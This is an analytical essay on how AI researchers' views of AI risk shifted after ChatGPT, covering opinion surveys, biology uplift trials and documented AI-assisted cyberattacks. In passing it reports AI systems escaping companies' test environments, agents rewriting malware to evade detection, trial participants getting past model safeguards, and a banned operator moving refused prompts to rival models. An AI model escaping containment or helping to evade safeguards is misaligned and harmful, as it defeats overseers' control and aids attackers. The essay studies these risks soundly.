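When OpenAI released ChatGPT in late November 2022, Bengio first looked for its failures. He found cases where it became incoherent, which suggested to him that machines were still far from deliberate reasoning. Within a month or two he was more impressed. Bengio writes in his 2023 essay that the best systems had largely mastered language, which he and many others had not expected. GPT-4 followed in March 2023 and reasoned noticeably better, although he thought OpenAI had probably changed little except the computing power, training time and data.

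Bengio had also spent more than two years on a new way to train neural networks that might close the remaining gap in reasoning. If computing power alone had brought AI this far, and a method like his could close that gap, human-level AI might be much closer than he had assumed. He shortened his forecast from decades or centuries to 5 to 20 years, with 90% confidence.

Bengio also became worried about misuse. Language models contained a lot of knowledge about people and society that someone might one day exploit against democracy or public safety. Fine-tuning, or just a well-chosen instruction, could adapt an apparently harmless model for malicious use at almost no cost, with very little data and less skill than before. The program AutoGPT had shown that people could cheaply turn a chat model into an agent that pursues goals on the internet. Bengio signed an open letter asking for more caution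 about systems more powerful than GPT-4.

The shorter forecast matters mostly for loss of control, since a machine has to be very capable before it can escape its operators. The low cost of fine-tuning matters for misuse. Researchers at Salesforce had already pointed this out in 2019, but a cheaply altered model could now do more. Bengio's worry about misuse could therefore be right even if his forecast of when human-level AI will arrive is wrong.

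Bengio started reading more about AI safety only after he had become concerned, and he concluded that nobody knew how to make an AI agent controllable. He describes the change as painful, because people want to believe that their work does good, and he writes about his fears for a grandchild who was then 20 months old. Pride in his work may have kept him from seeing the danger earlier, and fear may lead him to exaggerate it now.

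### Hinton and the extinction statement

Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Bengio and Yann LeCun, also began to warn the public in 2023. Bengio credits him with an argument about computer hardware, which Hinton made in a talk at Cambridge that May. People share what they know by talking, which conveys about 39 bits a second. Computers can exchange information many orders of magnitude faster and calculate exactly, so many copies of one AI system can learn different things at once and share the results. Hinton concluded that a machine built on the principles of human intelligence would automatically become more capable than people.

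That argument is about how powerful AI could become, and it applies even if everyone who uses AI means well. Hinton has also worried about who gets hold of it, and has compared open weights with nuclear weapons. The comparison conveys how serious and irreversible he thinks a release could be. But unlike a bomb, which needs scarce materials and has almost no peaceful use, a model is easy to copy and most people use it for ordinary work. Weights are therefore harder to contain than bombs, and restricting them deprives the public of more.

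In May 2023, Hinton and Bengio signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, along with hundreds of researchers and executives, including the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The statement, which *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reproduces, called for the world to treat the risk of extinction from AI as a priority comparable to pandemics and nuclear war. It did not mention misuse, open weights or publication, so a signature shows that someone took the risk of extinction seriously, but not that they wanted researchers to publish less.

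### Sutskever and the GPT-4 report

OpenAI's 98-page technical report on GPT-4 did not disclose the model's size, its training data or method, or the hardware and computing power used to train it, citing competition and safety. Critics suggested, as they had over GPT-2, that the company rename itself "ClosedAI". Ilya Sutskever, by then OpenAI's chief scientist, defended the decision in an interview with The Verge, quoted in *OpenAI is getting trolled for its name after refusing to be open* (Mollman, 2023). "Flat out, we were wrong," he said of the company's earlier openness. He argued that it made no sense to open-source AI if it was going to become extremely powerful, and he expected this to be obvious to everyone within a few years.

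Sutskever also told The Verge, about the secrecy around GPT-4, that safety was "not yet as salient a reason as the competitive side". *With GPT-4, OpenAI's chief scientist says the company has 'a recipe'* (Kahn, 2023) reports that he gave Fortune a similar answer the same week. He said the company did not want rivals to copy GPT-4 quickly, and that safety would become a reason for secrecy in the future, when models could easily do great harm. This is good evidence that competition was the main motive, because a company that wanted to look responsible would have had strong reason to put safety first.

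The details that OpenAI withheld support the same conclusion. A fraudster could misuse GPT-4 through the paid service without knowing how many parameters it had. A description of the training would have been useful only to people with enough money and skill to build a similar model, most of whom were commercial competitors. Secrecy could still have reduced misuse by delaying a rival that would release its own version with weaker safeguards. Leahy had made a related complaint about the GPT-3 paper.

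Mollman suggests another possible motive. Artists were suing several companies that had trained image generators on their work, and a detailed list of training data might have exposed OpenAI to similar claims. When The Verge asked Sutskever whether he could rule out pirated material in OpenAI's data, he did not reply.

"We were wrong" also overstates how much Sutskever's own view had changed. In private emails in January 2016, he had already treated openness as temporary, so by 2023 he was publicly describing a change he had long expected to make. His argument about dangerous models may still be correct, but his case is weaker evidence than Bengio's that events after 2022 changed a researcher's mind.

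### Altman and movement towards openness

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, moved the other way. In early 2025 a Reddit user asked him whether the company would release model weights. He replied that it was discussing this and that he personally thought OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" (quoted in Willison, 2025). He added that some of his colleagues disagreed and that a new open-source strategy was not the company's highest priority. OpenAI later released the open-weight gpt-oss models, but it still mainly sold closed models, according to *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025).

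Altman did not say that he now thought misuse less likely, but the market had changed. The French company Mistral and the Chinese companies Alibaba and DeepSeek had released open-weight models, and the number of such models was growing faster than that of closed ones. In 2023 OpenAI was ahead and had a commercial reason to keep its methods secret. By 2025 secrecy was losing it users and goodwill among developers who preferred open models. Its leaders may have been sincere both times, but statements that change with a company's interests are weak evidence of how dangerous its models are. The doubts Jack Clark published in 2024 about restricting open models are better evidence of a real change of view, because by then he worked for Anthropic, which sells closed ones.

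### The researchers who did not move

LeCun, the third winner of the 2018 Turing Award, was the best-known opponent of the warnings in 2023, when he was chief AI scientist at Meta. He doubted that language models would lead to human-level AI and thought open models were safer than leaving the technology to a few companies. Bengio calls him a friend and has debated him many times.

In his 2024 essay *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, Bengio answered objections he had heard. Some people said that language models merely predict the next word and have no true intelligence, and he replied that the danger depends on what a system can do, whatever is happening inside it. Others thought it too early to regulate machines that nobody could yet describe. Bengio answered that laws and treaties take years or decades to prepare, and that most AI researchers, himself included,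 had expected to wait decades for something as capable as ChatGPT. Some feared that slower progress would delay cures for disease, and he replied that a longer life was not worth a serious risk of everyone dying. Some critics asked him to stop talking about catastrophe because it distracted from existing harms to human rights, but he thought a democracy could discuss both.

These exchanges rest on a disagreement about who has to prove what. Bengio wants very strong evidence before anyone concludes that there is nothing to worry about, because the possible harm is so large. His 2023 essay illustrates this with two physicists who discussed a nuclear chain reaction in 1939. Enrico Fermi gave it a 10% chance and thought the cautious course was to play the possibility down, while Leo Szilard thought it was to assume that the reaction would happen and prepare. Scientists are trained to behave like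 Fermi and avoid claims they cannot support, so two researchers can agree about the evidence and still disagree about whether to raise an alarm. But almost any technology could conceivably lead to disaster, and precautions have drawbacks too, so anyone following Szilard's rule needs a way to decide which possibilities are serious enough to prepare for.

Most of the objections Bengio answers concern machines that surpass people. A researcher could accept all of these objections and still worry that criminals will fine-tune today's models.

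Hinton discussed these questions with two prominent sceptics, Andrew Ng and Fei-Fei Li, at the Ai4 conference in Las Vegas in August 2026. Ng co-founded the education company Coursera and used to lead the research group Google Brain. Li, a professor at Stanford, created ImageNet, a collection of labelled pictures that helped start the AI boom of the 2010s. Buntz (2026) reports in *Where AI pioneers Hinton, Li and Ng converge and diverge* that Ng and Li acknowledged the risks to cybersecurity but were more worried about extreme rhetoric.

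Ng accused leading AI companies of spreading fear to get laws passed against open-weight models, which compete with the companies' own products. He attributed models' skill at hacking to their training on the public internet, where they learn a little of everything, from school exams to cyberattacks. In his view, this skill does not mean that AI is becoming a separate species that could take over the world. He expected people to keep an important advantage for decades because they know so much about their own lives and work that models do not.

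Sutskever's remarks about competition give Ng's accusation some support. But a company can exaggerate a real danger, and the accusation does not fit Hinton, who left Google in 2023. At the conference Hinton was suspicious of the companies too, and compared their resistance to regulation with the tobacco industry's. He described recent cases of AI systems escaping from the closed environments where companies were testing them. He also described University of Toronto research on a computer worm, a program that spreads by itself. This worm uses a language model to find new security flaws as it spreads, while conventional worms look for the same flaw every time.

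Li objected to treating openness as an either-or choice. In nuclear physics, she said, scientists generally publish their papers while governments tightly control uranium. The comparison suits AI research well because it allows for open papers alongside restrictions on whatever is dangerous. Model weights are hard to classify in this scheme because, like uranium, they are what makes the technology work, but they can be copied as easily as a paper.

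By 2026, nobody on that stage denied that people could misuse AI, but they disagreed about how likely machines are to escape human control and about whether the companies that issue warnings should be believed.

### What researchers thought before ChatGPT

The views of a few famous people don't show what a whole profession thinks. A team at University College London (UCL) counted 165,226 different authors in its collection of AI papers that appeared online between January 2020 and February 2024. Surveys of AI researchers by several groups suggest that opinion had shifted before ChatGPT.

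The earliest survey in the series, reported in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017), took place in May and June 2016. It went to 1,634 people who had published at the 2015 NIPS or ICML conferences, and 352 replied. Of these, 48% thought society should give higher priority to research aimed mainly at minimising the potential risks of AI, and 12% thought it should give less. Later reports on the same survey put the first figure at 47% or 49%. The question's examples of such research included making algorithms easier to interpret and studying long-term threats to human existence, but the question did not mention criminals or other malicious users.

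Zhang, Dafoe and others asked a similar question in September and October 2019, during the dispute over GPT-2. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues, 2021) reports that 524 of the 3,030 researchers contacted answered at least part of the survey. This time 68% wanted AI safety to have higher priority. But the definition of AI safety had changed to making systems more robust, more trustworthy and better at following their operators' intentions. Few engineers would object to those goals, and Zhang and colleagues warn that the new wording may explain some of the increase.

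In the same survey, 59% agreed that research institutions should practise pre-publication review, although only 20% agreed strongly. In the question, this meant a strong norm or policy of serious discussion about the ethics of publishing a piece of work. It did not include giving anyone the power to stop publication, so a researcher could support such discussion and still oppose a board like the one that judged the bird flu papers.

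Researchers also said how openly people should share different parts of their work. While 84% said that researchers must always share a general description of their methods, the strictest answer available, only 22% said this about the trained model. The other 78% could still favor sharing models, since the other answers included encouraging researchers to share and requiring a very strong reason not to. On average, researchers thought sharing models should be encouraged but not required. They may have been considering commercial interests or the work involved, as well as misuse.

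Their views on military uses were much firmer: 58% strongly opposed other researchers working on lethal autonomous weapons, the subject of the protests of the 2010s, and 31% said they would resign, or threaten to, if their own organisation took up such work.

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, repeated the 2016 survey in 2022. It contacted about 4,271 people who had published at NeurIPS or ICML in 2021, and 738 replied. *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?*, which came out almost four months before ChatGPT, reports that 69% wanted society to give safety research higher priority. Because the question used the same wording as in 2016, including the original definition of safety research, the new definition introduced in 2019 cannot explain the whole increase.

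### Shorter forecasts without more alarm

The next survey took place in the autumn of 2023, after ChatGPT, GPT-4 and the public warnings. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) wrote to everyone they could reach who had published in any of six leading conferences and journals the year before, and 2,778 people replied. Their paper, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, reports that 70% wanted safety research to have higher priority.

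| Survey year | Replies | Response rate | Where they had published | Wanted AI safety to have higher priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | NIPS, ICML | 48% |
| 2019 | 524 | 17% | NeurIPS, ICML | 68% (different definition) |
| 2022 | 738 | 17% | NeurIPS, ICML | 69% |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | Six conferences and journals | 70% |

On this measure, the events that changed Bengio's mind had almost no effect on his profession. But researchers were answering whether society should prioritise safety research more than it does now, and that baseline changes each year. Someone who wanted spending to double in 2016 would no longer have wanted an increase in 2023 if it had doubled by then. If society already gave safety research more priority by 2023, a steady 70% means that researchers wanted more than before in absolute terms.

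Researchers' forecasts moved earlier, as Bengio's had. In 2022 they gave machines an even chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people by 2060, and a year later they gave the same odds for 2047. Yet the share who gave at least a 10% chance to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, fell from 48% to 38%. Two other questions that asked directly about extinction got nearly the same answers in both years. Many researchers came to expect powerful AI sooner without becoming more afraid of it. Bengio's conclusion also depended on his belief that nobody knew how to control such machines, and many of his colleagues may not have shared that belief.

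The 2023 survey also asked researchers about eleven worrying scenarios. Of those surveyed, 73% thought that AI helping dangerous groups make powerful tools, such as engineered viruses, deserved substantial or extreme concern over the next thirty years. The same share said this of authoritarian rulers using AI to control their populations, and 86% said it of the spread of false information. Although large majorities worried about misuse, most did not favor slower progress. Asked what speed of progress would make them most hopeful for humanity, 38% chose faster than at present and 35% chose slower.

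### Which worry comes first?

In June and July 2024, a team at UCL invited 99,516 people who had published AI papers to take a survey. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) analysed 4,260 replies, more than any earlier survey of AI researchers had collected. Much of the paper is based on 3,718 written answers to an open question, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" The team read the answers and sorted them into about fifty categories. Malicious use was the most common at 10.6%, followed by "misuse" at 9.9%, misinformation at 8.8% and the effect on jobs at 7.1%. Existential risk, meaning catastrophic or irreversible harm from advanced AI, accounted for 3.4%.

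Whether malicious use ranks first depends on how the team defined its categories. The team defined "misuse" as incorrect or inappropriate use, which could include honest mistakes, but its example was an answer about a powerful tool in the wrong hands. If most of the misuse answers were about deliberate harm, the share of researchers worried about it could be close to 20%. Fraud and manipulation had their own small categories. The team also counted worries about alignment and control (4.0%) separately from existential risk, although many people would group them together. Karanam, who did most of the sorting, writes in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that few of the people who mentioned misuse described what they had in mind. The survey therefore shows that misuse is a common worry, but not whether researchers meant pandemics or students cheating in exams.

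O'Donovan and colleagues consider existential risk overrepresented in public debate and criticise AI Impacts for asking researchers to put a probability on extinction. When they first published their results, they complained that the range of researchers' views was being "drowned out" by a few powerful people (Tech Brew, 2025). The two surveys conflict less than this suggests. The typical researcher in 2023 put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 5%. Someone can believe that and still name fraud or unemployment as their main worry, because those seem far more likely to affect them. Similarly, 73% can be seriously concerned about dangerous groups when allowed to choose any number of scenarios, even if only about a tenth choose malicious use as their single greatest worry.

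Two thirds of respondents to the UCL survey also thought that whoever builds an AI system is responsible for what it does in the world. This may be a change, since several of the critics Shevlane interviewed between 2019 and 2021 had left that responsibility to governments and society, but no earlier survey asked the same question to confirm it. Most respondents also agreed that advanced AI models should be open source, so worry about malicious use had evidently not persuaded the majority to give up on openness. The survey did not define "open source", however, and some respondents may have meant published code rather than downloadable weights.

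### Why the surveys do not show a clean trend

No series of figures tracks concern about misuse over time. AI Impacts has asked almost the same questions each time, but its results over several years cover the pace of progress, the chance of extremely bad outcomes and the priority of safety research. The 2019 survey asked how important it was for companies and governments to manage various problems, the 2023 survey asked how much concern certain scenarios deserved, and UCL asked respondents to describe one worry in their own words.

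Small changes in a survey question's wording can greatly alter the answers. In 2023, researchers gave an even chance that machines would do all *tasks* better than people by 2047, but all *occupations* only by 2116, although the two mean nearly the same thing. A difference of a few percentage points between surveys that ask different questions therefore means very little.

The surveys also reached different people. AI Impacts wrote to authors at leading conferences and journals and paid those who took part. UCL contacted a much wider group, including social scientists who study AI, and did not pay them. UCL reports a response rate of 7.6%, counting everyone who started its survey. AI Impacts' *FAQ* puts UCL's rate at 4%, which is about the share whose answers UCL analysed. The *FAQ* argues that people alarmed about AI did not distort the 2023 results, because the invitation did not mention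 risk and researchers who had given the subject little thought also typically put the chance of extinction at 5%.

That is a good reply to one kind of bias, but 85% of the people AI Impacts contacted did not answer. If only half of those people wanted safety research to have higher priority, the figure for everyone contacted would be 53% instead of 70%. It is fairly safe to conclude that a majority wanted this, but the majority could be well below 70%.

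None of these surveys shows how individual researchers changed their minds, either. A field can become more concerned because its members reconsider or because new people join with different views. AI grew quickly in these years, and in 2023 the typical respondent had worked in their area for only five years. Many respondents had therefore never held the views that Bengio gave up.

Knowledge of AI safety may explain some of the disagreement. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that many AI experts had little exposure to the field's basic concepts. In the 2019 survey, people who knew more about AI safety were more likely to support pre-publication review. But reading about risk may not make researchers cautious, since those who are already worried have more reason to read about it, as Bengio did after he became worried.

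The UCL answers also came almost two years before Anthropic gave selected companies access to Mythos Preview, so they cannot show how researchers reacted to models this good at finding software flaws. AI Impacts repeated its survey in 2024, and its FAQ lists the results as forthcoming.

The newest evidence comes from a smaller group of 272 experts, who rated 24 risks over three rounds in late 2025 for Saeri, Graham and colleagues' *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026). After each round, they could read one another's reasons and revise their answers. Weapons and cyberattacks were among the five risks they rated most severe, along with dangerous capabilities in AI systems, competition between developers, the centralisation of power and false information. They gave weapons and cyberattacks more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years, even if governments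 and companies took practical precautions.

This panel is not a sample of the profession. An event could count as a catastrophe if it caused more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses, and the second threshold is much lower. The experts put the chance of catastrophe above 5% for all 24 risks, including those that researchers in other surveys rarely mention. Their ranking of the risks is probably more informative than the percentages.

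## How much do today's models help people who want to cause harm?

Testing models, comparing people who use them with people who don't, and investigating real attacks all provide more direct evidence than the opinions of the 272 experts who rated AI risks in late 2025. The aim is usually to measure "uplift", which is how much better someone can do a harmful task with AI than with other resources, such as a search engine. A model can answer a dangerous question perfectly and still provide no uplift if the answer was already easy to find or the person asking can't act on it.

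The table lists four kinds of evidence, from the weakest to the strongest.

| Evidence | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge test | A model can answer questions that experts find hard | Whether anyone could act on the answers |
| Expert-level task test | A model can complete a piece of specialist work | Whether an unskilled person could get the same work out of it, and whether the result would hold up outside a computer |
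| Controlled trial | How much better people do with a model than without one | How people with more skill, more time or a newer model would do |
| Documented misuse | Somebody used a model in a real attack or weapons project | How common this is, and what the person would have managed without AI |

Documented misuse is the best evidence that harm is happening. But controlled trials are still the better way to measure how much AI helps, because an investigator who catches a criminal using AI can rarely compare them with a similar criminal who didn't use it.

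### Tests of models in biology

The Virology Capabilities Test measures how well models can give practical help with experiments that have gone wrong. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) note in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* that the best model in 2025 outperformed 94% of expert virologists on this test, even in the experts' own specialities. In *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that many questions in tests of this kind no longer reveal much about models' abilities. Recent gains came mostly on difficult tasks that may matter more for real danger.

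Tests that give a model a task are closer to a scientist's work than knowledge tests are. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, describes one that OpenAI used for its latest models. The model had to predict whether experiments would support a hypothesis. Memorisation is a common problem with knowledge tests, but this test used 21 unpublished results from seven academics, so the model could not have memorised the answers. Another test measured how much of a laboratory workflow the model could carry out alone, in simulation and on harmless organisms.

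*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review from September, reports that AI agents beat the median expert at designing DNA fragments, automating laboratory work and evading the screening of DNA orders. The screening result is the most worrying, because screening is one of the few checks on who can buy dangerous genetic material. But all these tests measure what a model can do by itself or when an expert uses it. Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, argued from examples that models could already guide motivated users in developing biological weapons. Their examples of good advice are a reason for concern but don't show whether an untrained person could follow it.

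### Trials that compare people with and without AI

The first trials found that language models helped little. The September review describes an OpenAI study of 100 people in which participants with GPT-4 were slightly more accurate on tasks related to biological threats than those with only the internet, but the difference could have been chance. RAND, an American research institute, had teams plan biological attacks with or without a language model, and the plans were about equally viable. The exercise involved only 15 teams and used models from the summer of 2023.

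Four trials reported in 2026 tested newer models. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) put novices in a real laboratory. Zhang and colleagues gave novices biology problems to solve on a computer. In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), most of whom worked at Amazon, asked people to write plans for imaginary attacks. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small planning exercise that Beam's developer ran on a pre-launch version of the model.

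| Trial | Participants | Comparison | Task | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues | 153 novices | AI and internet, or internet only | Eight weeks of laboratory work resembling the production of a virus | 5.2% finished the core tasks with AI, 6.6% without |
| Zhang and colleagues | 57 novices | AI and internet, or internet only | Eight sets of biology problems | 4.16 times as accurate with AI |
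| Gupta and colleagues | 527 non-experts | AI, or internet search | Written plans for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks | Material uplift for radiological plans only |
| *Beam Model Technical Report* | 20 novices | Beam, or the Chinese model Kimi K3 | Written plan for reconstructing a virus | Median score of zero in both groups |

The laboratory trial is the most realistic of the four. Participants, most of them undergraduates, had 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory. They received training in safety and in using AI. They had no instructions for the experiments and had to work out which materials they needed. About half could use leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the companies' usual safety filters. Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks, as did five of the 76 without it.

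So few people finished that the trial could have detected only a very large effect. Even if ten people with AI had finished, twice as many as without it, the difference would not have been statistically significant by the usual standard. Hong and colleagues therefore looked for smaller signs of progress. People with AI succeeded more often at growing cells (69% against 55%) and did so about six days sooner. They were also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. Combining all the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 (AI made success less likely) to 2.62. This is good evidence against a fivefold uplift from the models of mid-2025, but weak evidence against a modest one.

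Participants with and without AI both named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Over the eight weeks, those with AI came to think it had helped them less, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

The computer-based trial by Zhang and colleagues gave a very different result. Participants with AI were about four times as accurate as those without it (the plausible range was 2.63 to 6.87), and they beat experts on three of the four problem sets that had expert scores. However, the experts had no AI and only 15 to 30 minutes per question, while participants could spend up to 13 hours on the hardest problems. Models working alone often did better than novices using them, so people who were better at using AI could probably have gained more. About 90% of participants reported little difficulty getting potentially dangerous information despite the models' safeguards.

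*Novice Uplift?*, a critique of the study, argues that nearly all the problems were too harmless to reveal much about weapons. The objection is fair, and the fourfold figure does not show that AI makes anyone four times as likely to succeed in making a weapon. The figure is still strong evidence that AI lets untrained people solve biology problems that used to require an expert.

Amazon's trial covered a wider range of weapons. Most participants had taken at least one relevant college course but had no degree in the subject. They played an attacker with a fixed budget, and experts graded their plans without knowing which ones involved AI. Some participants used the model from the start, while others wrote a plan without it and used it to revise the plan the next day. Gupta and colleagues called an improvement "material" only if it was statistically significant, was at least a tenth of the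 grading scale, and appeared in both new and revised plans.

Only the radiological plans met that standard. However, the experts judged the instruction to be as good as an expert's in 69% of the AI-assisted chemical plans and 19% of the biological ones. A model can therefore give expert-level instruction without making people's plans materially better than an internet search would. After Amazon retrained the model and improved its filters, a second round of testing found no material uplift. The experts could only estimate the plans' chances of success, because nobody carried them out.

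Beam's developer concluded that neither model it tested offers material help to novices, but its trial doesn't support so strong a claim. The trial had only 20 participants and no group without AI, and the averages depended on a few people. Eight of the ten people using Kimi K3 scored zero, and the other two scored 66 points between them. The typical participant clearly made no progress with either model. But the danger comes from the rare person who succeeds, and a trial this small can hardly measure how often that happens.

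Larger trials are slow. According to METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, the laboratory trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year. Hong and colleagues published their results in February 2026, about six months after the last session, and by then companies had released better models.

### Were the novices clumsy or badly advised?

Many people took the laboratory result as proof that biology depends on "tacit knowledge", know-how that comes from practice and is hard to write down. On November 6, 2026, researchers at RAND and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio published a different explanation in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), after going through participants' notebooks and their conversations with the models.

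The reanalysis focused on a task in which participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA and then assemble them by hand. Of the 60 people with AI who requested materials, the original study counted 56 as having chosen correctly. Only 12 finished the task, so it looked as if most had failed at the handwork. But many of the 56 had requested several pieces, including wrong ones. The notebooks showed that 27 of the 60 used the wrong pieces in their last attempt and another four used the wrong method. Only the other 29 could have succeeded, and 12 of them did. The success rate for the handwork was therefore as high as 41%, not the 21% that the original figures implied.

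Choosing the pieces is a computer task, and the models had often given wrong advice about it. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and cope better with badly worded questions. They expect that a new trial could find more uplift. This seems right, but the 29 people who chose correctly may also have been more capable than the rest. If so, better advice would have helped the others less than the 41% suggests.

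### AI in real attacks on computers

Hacking does not require a laboratory, so a model that breaks into systems in a test can do much the same in a real attack. By early 2026, AI agents had placed in the top 5% in cybersecurity competitions, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. By August, the open-weight model GLM 5.3 produced working attacks almost as often as Mythos Preview.

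Governments and companies have since confirmed attacks that relied heavily on AI. In November, Switzerland reported its first five cyberattacks involving AI agents. Four succeeded, including two against operators of critical infrastructure, according to The Hacker News' *Switzerland Confirms AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Breached Critical Infrastructure Operators* (2026). In December, Microsoft linked a tool called CyberStrikeAI to a break-in at an internet provider. The Hacker News' *Microsoft Details AI-Assisted ISP Attack That Compromised Three Peer Servers* (2026) reports that the attacker got into subscriber records and compromised three servers within 13 minutes.

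On November 16, Google reported what its analysts believe is the first cyberattack that AI ran from start to finish. *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026) describes a system that found flaws, wrote attacks and launched them without human involvement. Data on one of the attackers' servers suggested that the targets were French media, entertainment and education websites. The system was fast but left obvious traces, which may help defenders.

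Google also counted 22 flaws in August that attackers were using before the software's maker knew about them. The monthly average had been 11 earlier in 2026 and eight in 2025. The rise fits the idea that AI is helping attackers, but it covers a single month, and the count doesn't show which attackers used AI. Counts of published attacks can also exaggerate the threat. After programmers fixed two flaws in the web language PHP on October 21, hundreds of supposed attacks on them appeared online within days. Most of these did not work, and AI had probably written them.

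The most detailed record is Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers cases the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. In one, suspected members of the extortion group ShinyHunters took login credentials from more than 40 organisations in about 34 hours, and AI agents did nearly all the work. In another, a Russian-speaking spy used Claude against more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. When security software detected the spy's malware, AI agents rewrote the malware until the software no longer detected it. The same operation also stole more than 300,000 national identity records from a government agency in North Africa. People still chose the targets and reviewed what the agents had stolen.

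Anthropic concludes that attackers no longer need to be sophisticated to carry out sophisticated attacks, and says that individuals now run campaigns that would have needed many skilled people a year earlier. The cases support its claims about speed and scale quite well, since 34 hours is very little time for a theft of this size. The claim about skill depends on the company's judgement of what these people could have done without AI. Anthropic also chose the cases because they were notable, and says they are not typical. It found no malicious hacking with its strongest models, Fable and Mythos, so the record mostly covers what people did with weaker ones.

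### Weapons projects and suspicious biology

Anthropic's report also covers six projects involving conventional weapons, three in China, two in Russia and one in Yemen. The group in Yemen used Claude to write guidance software for rockets and missiles. The group test-fired a guided rocket, which apparently failed, and within hours its members asked Claude why. A team in Russia, probably freelancers, worked on software that would let a swarm of drones choose targets, including people, and detonate without human approval. In the projects to build weapons, the developers already had expertise and access to the hardware, and they used Claude in place of programmers.

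The five biological cases are much harder to judge. One researcher, in a country where Anthropic does not offer its services, spent weeks using Claude to plan experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals. The experiments had similar aims to the H5N1 research that alarmed the American biosecurity board in 2011, and such work could help people spot a dangerous strain early or make one. Anthropic's filters kept the researcher on its weakest models, and the company thinks these mainly provided clerical help with analysis and planning.

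In another case, a filter blocked a request involving a grant application for research that might make the chikungunya virus spread more easily and escape immunity. The request came through an unauthorised platform serving dozens of biologists. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the operator returned within days and began sending other companies' models prompts that Claude would refuse. One developer's safeguards are less useful if people can easily switch to a competitor.

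The people in these cases are working scientists, and Anthropic does not claim that they meant any harm. It became suspicious partly because some of them had links to military institutes and because they hid their identities. But scientists in countries without access to Claude have an innocent reason to hide where they are. In 30 days of activity linked to institutions of hostile states, the company found about 35 research projects, most of them ordinary civilian science. The cases show that people with laboratories and training want to use these models for dual-use work, though Anthropic does not take the cases as evidence of an imminent biological threat.

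### Disinformation, fraud and sexual images

In 2019, OpenAI mainly feared that people would use GPT-2 to produce false news in bulk. The cost of writing persuasive text has since fallen sharply. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, predicts that propaganda and recruitment will be among the most important ways terrorists use AI, because it makes tailored text, images and video cheap to produce.

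Cheap propaganda does not necessarily change elections. A false story has to reach voters, convince them and alter how they vote, and all three steps were difficult before AI. The Cornell experiments with GPT-2 measured only whether readers found a story credible. As Kapoor and colleagues pointed out, getting an audience probably costs much more than writing the story. To show that AI had affected an election, a researcher would have to separate its influence from that of ordinary campaigning and human-written false stories, and could not do so by counting fake articles or banned accounts.

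Fraud is simpler to measure because victims lose money. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* treats scams, fraud, blackmail and intimate images made without consent as well-documented uses of AI. Anthropic found a network of fake dating apps built to cheat their users. In November 2026, India's cybersecurity agency warned that attackers were using AI to trigger unauthorised payments at financial and technology companies, according to The Hacker News' *AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Trigger Unauthorized Payments at Indian Banks and Fintech Firms* (2026).

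Sexual deepfakes have spread since 2017 for similar reasons. Making one takes only a photograph and free software, and the image does harm even if everyone knows it is fake. The first International AI Safety Report (2025) noted that women and children suffer disproportionately. The 2018 report on malicious use predicted personalised fraud, and OpenAI's staff foresaw impersonation and automated abuse in 2019. Those forecasts have held up well. But fake news was prominent in the GPT-2 debate, and this drew attention away from crimes against individuals, which can succeed without a mass audience.

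### What the Safety Report and the Belfer Center expect

More than 100 experts contributed to the 2026 edition of the Safety Report, which Bengio chaired and which appeared on February 3 (PR Newswire, *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, 2026). Its firmest findings are about cyberattacks. According to ASIS International, an association of security professionals, the report found that criminals and state-sponsored groups actively use general-purpose AI in their attacks. At the launch, Bengio said that models' ability to help hackers had grown much faster than anyone's ability to detect and block such use (Transformer, *Yoshua Bengio*, 2026). He said this two months before Anthropic announced Mythos, and the attacks that Google, Microsoft and Switzerland have confirmed since then support his claim.

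The report's conclusions about biology are more tentative. Models can write laboratory instructions and help with failed experiments, which lowers some barriers. But the report finds substantial uncertainty about how much this raises the real risk, because making a weapon is difficult in practice. Inside Privacy, a legal blog, describes this uncertainty as one of the report's main conclusions about biology. The report also found that 23% of the best-performing AI tools for biology could be misused.

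Some of the uncertainty will be hard to remove. According to the report, researchers who study how AI helps with weapons, or publish what they find, may break national security laws or the treaties against biological and chemical weapons. Governments also classify much of the relevant data, so the published trials are only part of the existing evidence.

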